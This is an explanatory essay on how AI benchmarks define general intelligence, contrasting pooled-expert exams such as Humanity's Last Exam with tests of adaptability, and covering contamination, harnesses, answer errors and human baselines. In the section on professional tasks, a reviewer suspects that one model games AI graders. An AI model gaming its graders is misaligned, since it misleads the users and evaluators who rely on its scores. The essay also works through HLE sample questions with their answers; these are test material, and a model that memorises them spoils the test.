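# Defining general intelligence in AI benchmarks: breadth of expert knowledge or adaptability to new problems

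## What a test of general intelligence has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with a broad range of abilities, usually judged against human intelligence. The term distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one kind of task, however well. Researchers and companies mostly judge how close a system is to AGI by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. These benchmarks rest on different ideas of general intelligence, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

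An early use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. The term spread separately, through a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the two editors thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and around 2002 Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the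 computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term appealed to many researchers because they felt that projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had narrowed their field to single tasks.

Neither AGI nor intelligence has a generally accepted definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines six candidate definitions of intelligence, including performance on IQ tests, adaptation to an environment and efficiency in learning, and finds that none is widely accepted. Goertzel concedes that "general" cannot be literal, since every real system will solve some kinds of problems better than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. The dispute matters whenever a company claims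 to have achieved AGI. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, released on 3 September 2026. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in holding that a definition of this kind can be more or less satisfactory for a purpose, but never simply right or wrong. Carnap's example was probability. He found that scholars who attacked each other's definitions were often using the same word for two ideas, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. "General intelligence" may also be one term for two ideas.

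An AI system might answer graduate-level questions in fifty fields, from organic chemistry to Roman law, but fail at a simple game whose rules nobody has explained to it. Another might know little chemistry and no law but work out the game's rules in a few moves. Anyone designing a test of general intelligence has to decide which performance counts as evidence of it. The first system would score higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from specialists in many fields, and the second would score higher on the ARC-AGI tests, in which the test-taker must infer unfamiliar rules.

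The question seldom comes up with people, because a person who knows graduate chemistry had to learn it from a limited number of books and lessons, so the knowledge is itself a sign of an ability to learn. A large language model, a program trained to predict the next word, acquires its knowledge from a far larger body of text. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to devour the entire internet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google replies, in effect, that how a model learned matters less than what it can do. Predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world, and language models have done things that nobody directly trained them to do.

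### From an idea to a score

In psychological testing, a construct is the property that a test is designed to measure, such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the test's designers operationalise it by choosing tasks, a scoring method and a threshold that together stand in for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

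Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. A high score on GSM8K shows that a model can solve many school word problems, but the claim that it can reason logically in general needs further evidence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report the score as if it were the ability, although users and policymakers want to know whether the system can do mathematics.

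Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of all the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is meant to measure. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not cover everything developers cite when they launch a model.

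Turning general intelligence into a test requires four choices: which tasks to include, whose performance to use as the standard, how to combine the scores, and what score to count as success.

The choice of tasks settles much of the definition of general intelligence. Mitchell told Scientific American that when it became clear machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which excludes tasks such as folding laundry. Smaller decisions about tasks also affect what a test measures. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from these questions would therefore be a poor guide to performance on larger numbers.

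Kearns notes that language models are "superhuman" on many benchmarks in the sense that they beat average human accuracy. That comparison is meaningful for a quiz about everyday facts, but it means very little for graduate chemistry, which most people have never studied. The natural comparison there is with a chemist. But a chemist is not a suitable standard for Roman law, so a test that covers both subjects needs either two specialists or one person whose lack of knowledge in most fields the designers are willing to accept. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without specifying an individual for comparison.

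Choosing how to combine scores involves a theory of how different abilities contribute to general intelligence. Suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 0 on three abilities and another scores 60 on each. Both average 60. A designer who reports the average assumes that strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another, whereas one who reports the lowest score assumes that it cannot. The designer must also choose a threshold for success, because no score naturally marks where general intelligence begins. Even parity with people is a convention, and Goertzel says in Musser's article that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

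### Knowledge and reasoning in human tests

Psychologists met the contrast between the two imaginary systems long ago, in people. In 1943 Raymond Cattell proposed that general intelligence has two parts, which he later developed with his student John Horn. Crystallised ability is acquired knowledge and practised skill. A typical test item would be "Which organ produces insulin?" The test-taker either knows that it is the pancreas or does not, and no amount of thought will supply the answer. Fluid ability is the ability to solve problems for which no learned method is at hand. An item of this kind might be a grid of figures with the last one missing:

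| | | |
|---|---|---|
| white circle | grey square | black triangle |
| grey triangle | black circle | white square |
| black square | white triangle | ? |

Every row and column contains each shape once and each shade once, so the missing figure is a grey circle. A test-taker has to discover this rule but needs almost no knowledge to solve the item.

Whether a puzzle tests learned skill or adaptability depends on the test-taker as well as the puzzle. Someone who has practised on five hundred such grids knows to look for shapes and shades that occur once per line, so solving another is largely a matter of practised skill. This is even more true of a machine whose developers have trained it on a million grids.

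Cattell's proposal grew out of a statistical finding. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Factor analysis is a method for summarising such patterns. It starts from the correlations among many tests and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, that could account for them. In the simplest version there is one factor, and each person's score on a test is

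score = loading × factor + remainder

where the loading expresses how closely the test follows the factor, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck. If all the scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a grid test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. The square of a loading gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for, here 64% for vocabulary and 36% for the grids.

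Broad sets of human tests produce a general factor, or *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given test. It summarises correlations but does not explain them. Horn accepted fluid and crystallised ability, added further broad abilities, and rejected a general factor above them. In an interview with Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan described IQ tests as snapshots of what a culture currently values and teaches. He noted that calculus was once beyond almost everyone, and that teenagers who pass it today are not necessarily more intelligent than their ancestors.

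Goertzel finds the name AGI attractive partly because it echoes *g*, but the statistics behind *g* do not transfer easily to machines. A general factor describes how members of a population differ, so researchers cannot extract one from a single machine's scores. They can extract one from a population of models. Kearns applied factor analysis to language models' results on a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. Bigger models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on different tests rise together. The dominant factor disappeared in an alternative statistical model in which size contributes to several separate capabilities. Correlated scores are therefore weak evidence that machines share anything like the general ability that some psychologists infer in people.

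### Contamination and the harness

A model can also get a high score for reasons that have little to do with the construct. If its training data contains test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination, the model can recall answers that the designers expected it to work out. Models did markedly worse on a fresh set of questions similar to those of GSM8K than on the original, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. This can happen without anyone cheating, because popular test items get copied around the internet, where developers collect their training text. A slower form of the problem arises when developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over the years their methods come to fit that benchmark in particular.

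How much harm contamination does depends on what the test is meant to measure. In a test of knowledge, it is fair for a model to have trained on the textbook, as a student would study it, but not on the answer key. In a test of fluid ability, training on the textbook is also a problem, because the questions are no longer new to a model that has already seen the method for solving them. The usual precautions are to keep some questions secret or to generate new ones automatically.

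The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what the model remembers between steps, which tools it can use and how its inputs are formatted. GSM8K, for example, was meant to measure reasoning, so its creators gave their model a calculator to keep arithmetic slips from counting against it. Another laboratory might run the same questions without a calculator and get a lower score from an equally good reasoner. For this reason, Bean and colleagues would build the calculation into the benchmark. The effect can be larger in a long game, where a model whose harness keeps notes on every earlier move has an easier task than one that must start each turn with no record. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and two published scores are comparable only if their harnesses are comparable too.

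### Breadth, depth and adaptability

People who call a system generally intelligent may be referring to its breadth, depth or adaptability. Breadth is the number of fields in which it is competent, and depth is how well it performs in each. Adaptability is its ability to learn the skill a new task requires, and a system that needs less experience to do this is more efficient. Musser illustrates the difference between breadth and depth by comparing pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Bach's complaint about systems that must read the whole internet concerns efficiency, so greater breadth or depth would not address it.

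Three hypothetical systems show how much the properties can vary independently. Each sits examinations in fifty fields, with a pass mark of 50%, and then plays an unfamiliar game until it has worked out the rules.

| System | Breadth: fields passed, out of 50 | Depth: average score in the fields passed | Adaptability: moves needed to learn the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 70% | 900 |
| B | 5 | 97% | 400 |
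| C | 12 | 60% | 30 |

A ranks first on breadth, B on depth and C on adaptability. Each system also has one second place and one third, so averaging the ranks produces a three-way tie. To pick a winner, a designer must give one property more weight than another, and the examination results cannot determine that weighting.

The number of moves is also a fair measure of adaptability only if the game is equally new to all three systems. If C's developers had trained it on hundreds of similar games, B might be the more efficient learner, even though it took 400 moves to C's 30, because it had no preparation.

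## Exams built from the knowledge of many experts

A designer who cares most about breadth and depth can build a pooled-expert exam, a benchmark for which specialists in many fields write questions with known answers, so that no one person could answer most of them. A model's score is the percentage of all the questions it gets right, which is an average across fields that gives more weight to fields with more questions.

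### MMLU and GPQA

In September 2020, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues released an early exam of this kind, MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition and religion to international law. According to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which traces the history of such tests, leading models had passed 90% by 2024. When every strong model scores in the nineties, an exam is no longer useful for comparing them. A harder version, MMLU-Pro, came out in June 2024, and the best models soon reached about 91% on that too.

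GPQA, from November 2023, is narrower, with roughly 500 questions covering only the hard sciences. Experts wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning a web search should not reveal the answer. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of these questions, on which Codesota recorded scores approaching 85%. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company Artificial Analysis' description of how it ranks models, listed MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests that no longer count towards the ranking.

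### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks has said he got the idea for a harder test from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought tests such as MMLU were too easy. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

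Questions had to be original and have one short answer that specialists would accept. The organisers told reviewers to reject any question that a web search could answer. Reviewers also had to reject questions beginning "Explain why" or "Give a proof of", because software cannot reliably mark the replies. Most questions need graduate-level training, but the guidelines also allowed some trivia, and the subjects include chess and classical ballet.

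Questions went to human reviewers only if they had first proved too hard for the leading models of the time. The submission site tested each question on GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and added two more OpenAI models for questions without images. Every model had to fail a question that required an exact answer, but at most one could get a multiple-choice question right, since its answer could have been a guess. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to change the question, for instance by adding more options.

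| Stage | Questions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the submission site | over 70,000 | |
| Questions that defeated the models | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Public exam at launch | 3,000 | 23% |
| Public exam after corrections | 2,500 | 83% |

Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then assessed the 13,000 questions in two rounds. In the first, they scored the questions and helped the question writers improve them. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose which questions to include. Reviews took three to five minutes on average, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The launch figure of 3,000 questions comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. After the launch, the organisers paid for reports of errors, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions whose answers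 were easy to find online. They also keep a private set of questions to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

In the final exam, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. About 14% include an image. A language model marks the replies, so a correct fraction still counts if the official answer is a decimal.

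Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, and no other subject area more than 10%. This affects how models compare. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% at launch and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%. But o3-mini got 18.6% in mathematics and only 5.2% in the humanities, where DeepSeek-R1 got 10.4%. If each of the exam's eight subject areas counted equally, o3-mini would score 10.0% and DeepSeek-R1 would stay at 8.5%, so most of the gap comes from the weight the organisers gave mathematics.

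HLE also has a measure of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model must attach a confidence between 0% and 100% to every answer. The usual calculation groups answers of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the percentage it got right:

calibration error = √( sum over groups of [share of answers × (confidence − accuracy)²] )

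Suppose a model gives 60% of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 10% of those right, and gives the other 40% with 50% confidence and gets 5% of those right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 80 and 45 points, and the calibration error is about 68. Every model at launch had a larger error, between 73 and 89.

### What the filter does to the scores

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the full exam at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers had used all four models to filter the questions, removing nearly all those the models could answer. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would score up to 4.8%, higher than every model except o1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

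A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 10,000 questions. Model A always answers 6,000 of them correctly, never answers 3,000 correctly, and gets the remaining 1,000 right half the time, so its true accuracy is 65%. The organisers run it once and build the exam from the 3,500 or so questions it fails. If A then takes the exam, it will get about 250 questions right, or 7%, because some of its earlier failures were bad luck. Model B is also right 65% of the time, but its failures are unrelated to A's, so it will score about 65% on the same exam. Anyone who saw only these two scores would think B was far more capable than A.

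Real models are less independent than this. xAI's Grok 2 was not used in the filter, yet it scored only 3.0%. The models of late 2024 evidently had many of the same gaps, probably because they had learned from similar text, so low scores did not depend only on which models the organisers chose. Still, a later model with different training could gain many points by filling those gaps without improving as much on graduate-level questions in general. To distinguish filling those gaps from general improvement, researchers would have to test old and new models on fresh questions that no model had filtered.

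The filter distorts initial scores and the rate of improvement more than high scores. A model that scores 80% has correctly answered most of a hard set of questions, however the organisers chose them.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Results on HLE come from several versions of the exam, which are not interchangeable.

| Date | Questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
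| Early 2025 | Full set | o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Early 2025 | Text-only | o1 | 7.8% | 84 |
| Early 2025 | Text-only | o3-mini | 13.4% | 80 |
| May 2026 | Full set | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| May 2026 | Full set | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Late 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% | |
| Late 2026 | HLE-Diamond | GPT-6.2 Astra | 72.2% | |

The May figures come from Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early by this measure. *Xpertbench* (2026), a paper that introduces a rival test, still used the launch figures in April 2026, when it put frontier models below 10% on HLE.

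HLE-Diamond is a refined selection of 1,000 questions that the organisers released on 22 September 2026. Artificial Analysis describes half as reasoning questions and half as knowledge questions. The rise from 46% to 80% therefore reflects both better models and a different exam, and cleaner questions alone can raise a score by several points. Contamination is also a risk, because HLE's public questions have been available since early 2025. The new set still separates models well. Gemini 4 Neon scored 71.3%, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 8.8%.

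A model that can search the web is taking a different test, because it can look up facts it never learned. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools for this reason or a similar one, and scores with search belong in a separate column. To find weak questions, the HLE organisers looked for those that a model got right with search but wrong without it. They checked these by hand and removed any whose answers were easy to find. Scores stayed about the same afterwards.

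Calibration has improved less than the fall in calibration error suggests. A model that was 100% confident in every answer would have a calibration error equal to the percentage it got wrong, so its error would fall whenever its accuracy rose. At Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy, such a model would have an error of about 54, hardly worse than Gemini's actual 51. GPT-5.4 Pro did improve, with an error of 38, compared with 56 for an always-certain model of the same accuracy.

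### Wrong and disputed answers

Accepting only questions that the models get wrong also lets in questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that solves one correctly is marked as failing. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer. Nearly all of them would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers, who had a few minutes for each.

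In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The sample was 321 text-only questions, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. FutureHouse's agent and independent specialists compared the official answers with published research. The research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes the audit, in which FutureHouse put the contradicted share at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, and blamed the incentive behind the exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

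One disputed question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists make this element a few atoms at a time, and the atoms decay almost at once, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a gas. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a comment on the audit, Metacelsus complains that question writers went for "gotchas" over deep questions. This is to be expected when people are paid for questions that defeat a model, since a trick question can defeat it as well as a hard one can.

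Phan and colleagues had run two audits before the release. Experts examined 200 questions, problematic types of question were removed or revised, and experts then examined another 200. The estimated rate of expert disagreement for the public set was 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five points either way for a sample of this size. In response to FutureHouse, Phan and colleagues reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions again, using several reviewers and a reply from each question's author, and found a rate of about 18%. When one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

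They argue in their defence that one reviewer can easily miss the evidence for an answer, such as a paper from decades ago. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which the literature may not cover. This is a fair reply to an audit that relies on published papers. But the main appeal of closed questions is that anyone can check the answers, and an outsider cannot check one that depends on an unpublished experiment.

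Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, produced a more thorough revision. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final human decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The faults in the revised questions could be in the answer, the wording or the explanation. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam than on the original. They gained 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer had been wrong.

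Those gains fit the view that errors in the exam caused some of the models' failures. They should be read with some caution, though, because models helped find and repair the errors, which could have biased the repairs towards answers that models tend to give. The revision also narrowed the exam. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct, and put doubtful questions from more interpretive fields in the uncertain set.

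### Recall and reasoning in two questions

*Xpertbench* argues that exams such as HLE mainly test recall or advanced retrieval. Two of the sample questions that Phan and colleagues published show that this claim is partly right but overstated.

One question is about a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail, embedded in the sheet of tissue where a tail muscle attaches. The test-taker must say how many paired tendons the bone supports. Specialist vocabulary makes the question hard to read, but a reader who understands it has nothing to work out. Even a very intelligent person can only guess the number unless they have dissected the tail or read a description of it.

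The other question, from computer science, concerns a random process on a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. A red counter and a blue counter start on two joined points. At each step, one counter, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour of the other counter's point. On which graphs will this process always settle into a pattern where every allowed placement of the two counters is equally likely? The five options include all connected graphs, all connected bipartite graphs and all connected graphs that are not bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured black or white so that every line joins a black point to a white one.

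Suppose first that all placements are already equally likely. If the blue counter stays on a point with four neighbours, a move can take the red counter from any of the four to any other with the same probability. The moves in each direction cancel out, so the placements remain equally likely. This is true on every graph, so it does not help us choose between the options.

Graphs differ in whether the counters can get from any placement to any other. They cannot on a graph in separate pieces, because neither counter can leave the piece it starts in. They also cannot on a bipartite graph. If red starts on a black point, blue is on a white one. Red must move to a neighbour of blue's point, and all of those are black, so red can never reach a white point and half the placements are out of reach.

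The counters can swap places on a triangle, which is not bipartite. If red starts on point 1 and blue on point 2, red can move to 3, then blue to 1, then red to 2. The counters can swap in a similar way around any loop with an odd number of points, and every connected graph that is not bipartite contains such a loop. A counter may also land back where it was, so the process cannot get stuck in a fixed cycle. The answer is the connected graphs that are not bipartite.

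Recalling a fact is not enough to answer this question, and a test-taker who knows all the definitions could still get it wrong, so HLE tests more than recall. But the reasoning uses standard material from a university course on probability, and a model may have been trained on thousands of similar exercises. A correct answer shows that the model can apply learned methods in a new combination, but not that it can learn a new method.

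### What a high score would show

Software can mark the short answers in an exam of this kind at low cost, and laboratories can compare results if they run the same questions in the same way. The exam covers a range of fields that no single examiner could judge. It is also relevant to work that people care about, since an assistant to a chemist needs to know chemistry. Texas A&M (2026) quotes Nguyen, who worked on HLE and presents it as a way to find out where AI systems are strong and where they struggle. Breaking scores down by subject serves this purpose well.

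Phan and colleagues write that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions and knowledge of advanced science, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or 'artificial general intelligence.'" They explain that HLE contains structured academic problems and leaves out open-ended research. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in Nature in January, drops the earlier description of HLE as the final academic benchmark of its kind.

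Much of research is deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when a result makes no sense. In HLE, specialists have already done this, and every question has a known answer. The exam also involves no learning, because attempting one question doesn't help a model answer the next.

A model's success on hard questions also implies less about its performance on easy ones than a person's would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly in single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four closely related prompts. Most of the errors involved reading images, so the weakness may be narrower than the average suggests.

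### From questions to professional tasks

Some researchers have responded by asking experts for pieces of work instead of questions. OpenAI's GDPval gives a model a task from one of 44 occupations, and the model produces a finished piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. According to *ShellBench* (2026), experts then choose between it and a professional's version without knowing which is which. The score includes a human baseline, so a model that the experts preferred half the time would be level with the professionals. A model that won in all 44 occupations would have beaten a composite expert, since no one person practises them all.

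Human grading is slow and expensive. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the realistic tasks while having software do most of the marking. Over 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, derived the benchmark's 55 fields from the US government's classification of occupations. They published only about a tenth of the 1,490 tasks, to limit contamination.

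Each task must produce a result that software can check. Recreating an existing game in a particular program is suitable, because software can play both versions with the same inputs and check whether the same things happen. "Design an RPG game with monsters" would be unsuitable because there is no correct result to compare it with. Many tasks also have a condition that the result must meet to score any points. For example, a plan for a cutting machine scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest is.

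Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three tiers. The best overall result in mid-2026 came from GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding and computer work.

| Tier | Tasks | Tasks completed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2 |

It completed 24.0% of all the tasks in full, and Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 22.0%. The overall completion rate is more informative than the result for the hardest tier, where no system completed more than one task. Sun and colleagues describe that tier as the tasks on which most current agents fail completely, so its result needs the same caution as HLE's launch scores.

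The new format tests whether a model can plan over hours, operate unfamiliar software and notice its own mistakes, which HLE does not. One serious error can spoil an otherwise good result. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established set of shorter command-line tasks, but it completed 23.3% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that can run on Linux without a graphical desktop. The harness also matters more in the new format. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2% of the public tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival harness, although Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness.

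In another respect the change is smaller than it looks, because the tasks still depend on specialist knowledge. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or approaching it in the wrong way. They conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of specialist knowledge. The agents often wrote improvised scripts where a professional would have used the standard software. Specialists learn this more from practice than from textbooks, but it is still expert knowledge. The tasks are new to the model but routine in the profession, and a developer could train a model on many similar ones.

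By November 2026 OpenAI was using Agents' Last Exam and an internal second version of GDPval to promote GPT-6.2 Astra. In his review of the model, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi says it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He also suspects that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will reward. If he is right, professional tasks with precise instructions will overstate the model's usefulness, as will any benchmark judged by another model.

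The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is meant to measure whether a system gets better at a job by doing it, which neither GDPval nor Agents' Last Exam shows. More than 50 professionals, including accountants, engineers and scientists, wrote its 120 tasks based on their own work, and the designers kept the tasks hard enough that agents could still improve with experience.

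## Whose ability sets the human standard

No person can match the professionals in all 44 of GDPval's occupations, but many people would call a model that did so "human level". That phrase can refer to at least four standards.

| Standard | What a machine has to match |
|---|---|
| A typical adult | Someone picked at random from the general public |
| A well-educated adult | One person with a good general education |
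| The best specialist in each field | A chemist in chemistry, a lawyer in law, and so on |
| All specialists combined | Anything that at least one specialist can do |

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to the first standard, because their organisers recruit test-takers from the general public. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the second. It defines AGI as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of well-educated people's combined knowledge. The paper distinguishes this human-level AI from economy-level AI. Hendrycks also helped create MMLU and HLE, which are pooled-expert exams, but he does not define general intelligence by them.

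Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a human baseline drawn from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This baseline falls between the first two standards.

A standard based on one person can still end up requiring the knowledge of a group. The sample questions that Hendrycks and colleagues give for general knowledge include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults know one of these, but far fewer know both. A machine must score 100% to count as AGI on their scale, so with enough questions like these it would need the combined knowledge of many well-educated adults.

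Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) quote him in a survey of definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He doesn't specify which humans. Proving a new theorem counts as something humans can do, even though most people can't, so his definition most naturally fits the fourth standard.

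### The composite expert in numbers

Suppose ten experts sit an exam that covers their ten fields equally. Each scores 90% in their own field and 20% in the other nine. Every expert then has the same overall score:

(90 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 27%

A composite expert is an imagined test-taker who scores as well in each field as a specialist in that field. The composite of these ten experts scores 90%. Suppose a machine scores 60% in every field. Its overall score is more than twice that of any of the ten experts, but it is 30 points behind the composite and loses to each expert in that expert's own field. A company could truthfully announce that its machine had beaten ten human experts, even though the machine was well below expert level in every field.

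The examiner could also count the questions that at least one expert gets right. If the experts' mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten miss a given question is 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about 1.3%.

| How the examiner combines the experts | Human score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the individuals' overall scores | 27% | 60% |
| Specialist's score in each field | 90% | 60% |
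| Questions that at least one expert gets right | about 99% | 60% |

The last figure can overstate the group's ability. On a multiple-choice exam with five options, an outsider who knows nothing will score about 20% by guessing. The nine outsiders therefore add correct answers by luck, and the group can't tell which answers to trust.

The gap between the individual and the composite also depends on how many fields the designer includes. With 50 fields and the same scores, each expert's overall result falls to 21.4%, though nobody has become less intelligent, while the composite stays at 90%. An exam that covers enough specialist fields will give any one person a score barely above chance.

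### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. A system's level depends on how well it performs on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
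| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This prevents a model from seeming superhuman at graduate chemistry just by outscoring people who never studied it.

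However, the rule changes the comparison group from task to task, so a Competent AGI has to match the median chemist in chemistry, the median translator in translation and the median programmer in programming. No one person does this across most skilled work. The Competent level is therefore also a composite, made from median practitioners instead of the best ones.

Even Morris and colleagues overlook this rule when they rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert at its task because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Their own definition requires comparing it with people who can draw.

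The standard would be demanding even if every task were one that all adults can do. Morris and colleagues decline to specify the exact share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high. Suppose there are ten tasks and performance on each is unrelated to performance on the others. A randomly chosen person has a one-in-two chance of reaching the median on each task. Only 11 people in 1,024, about 1%, would reach it on at least nine of the ten. If six tasks were enough, 38% of people would qualify. At the Expert level, about one person in 7,000 would reach the 90th percentile on at least six of the ten tasks.

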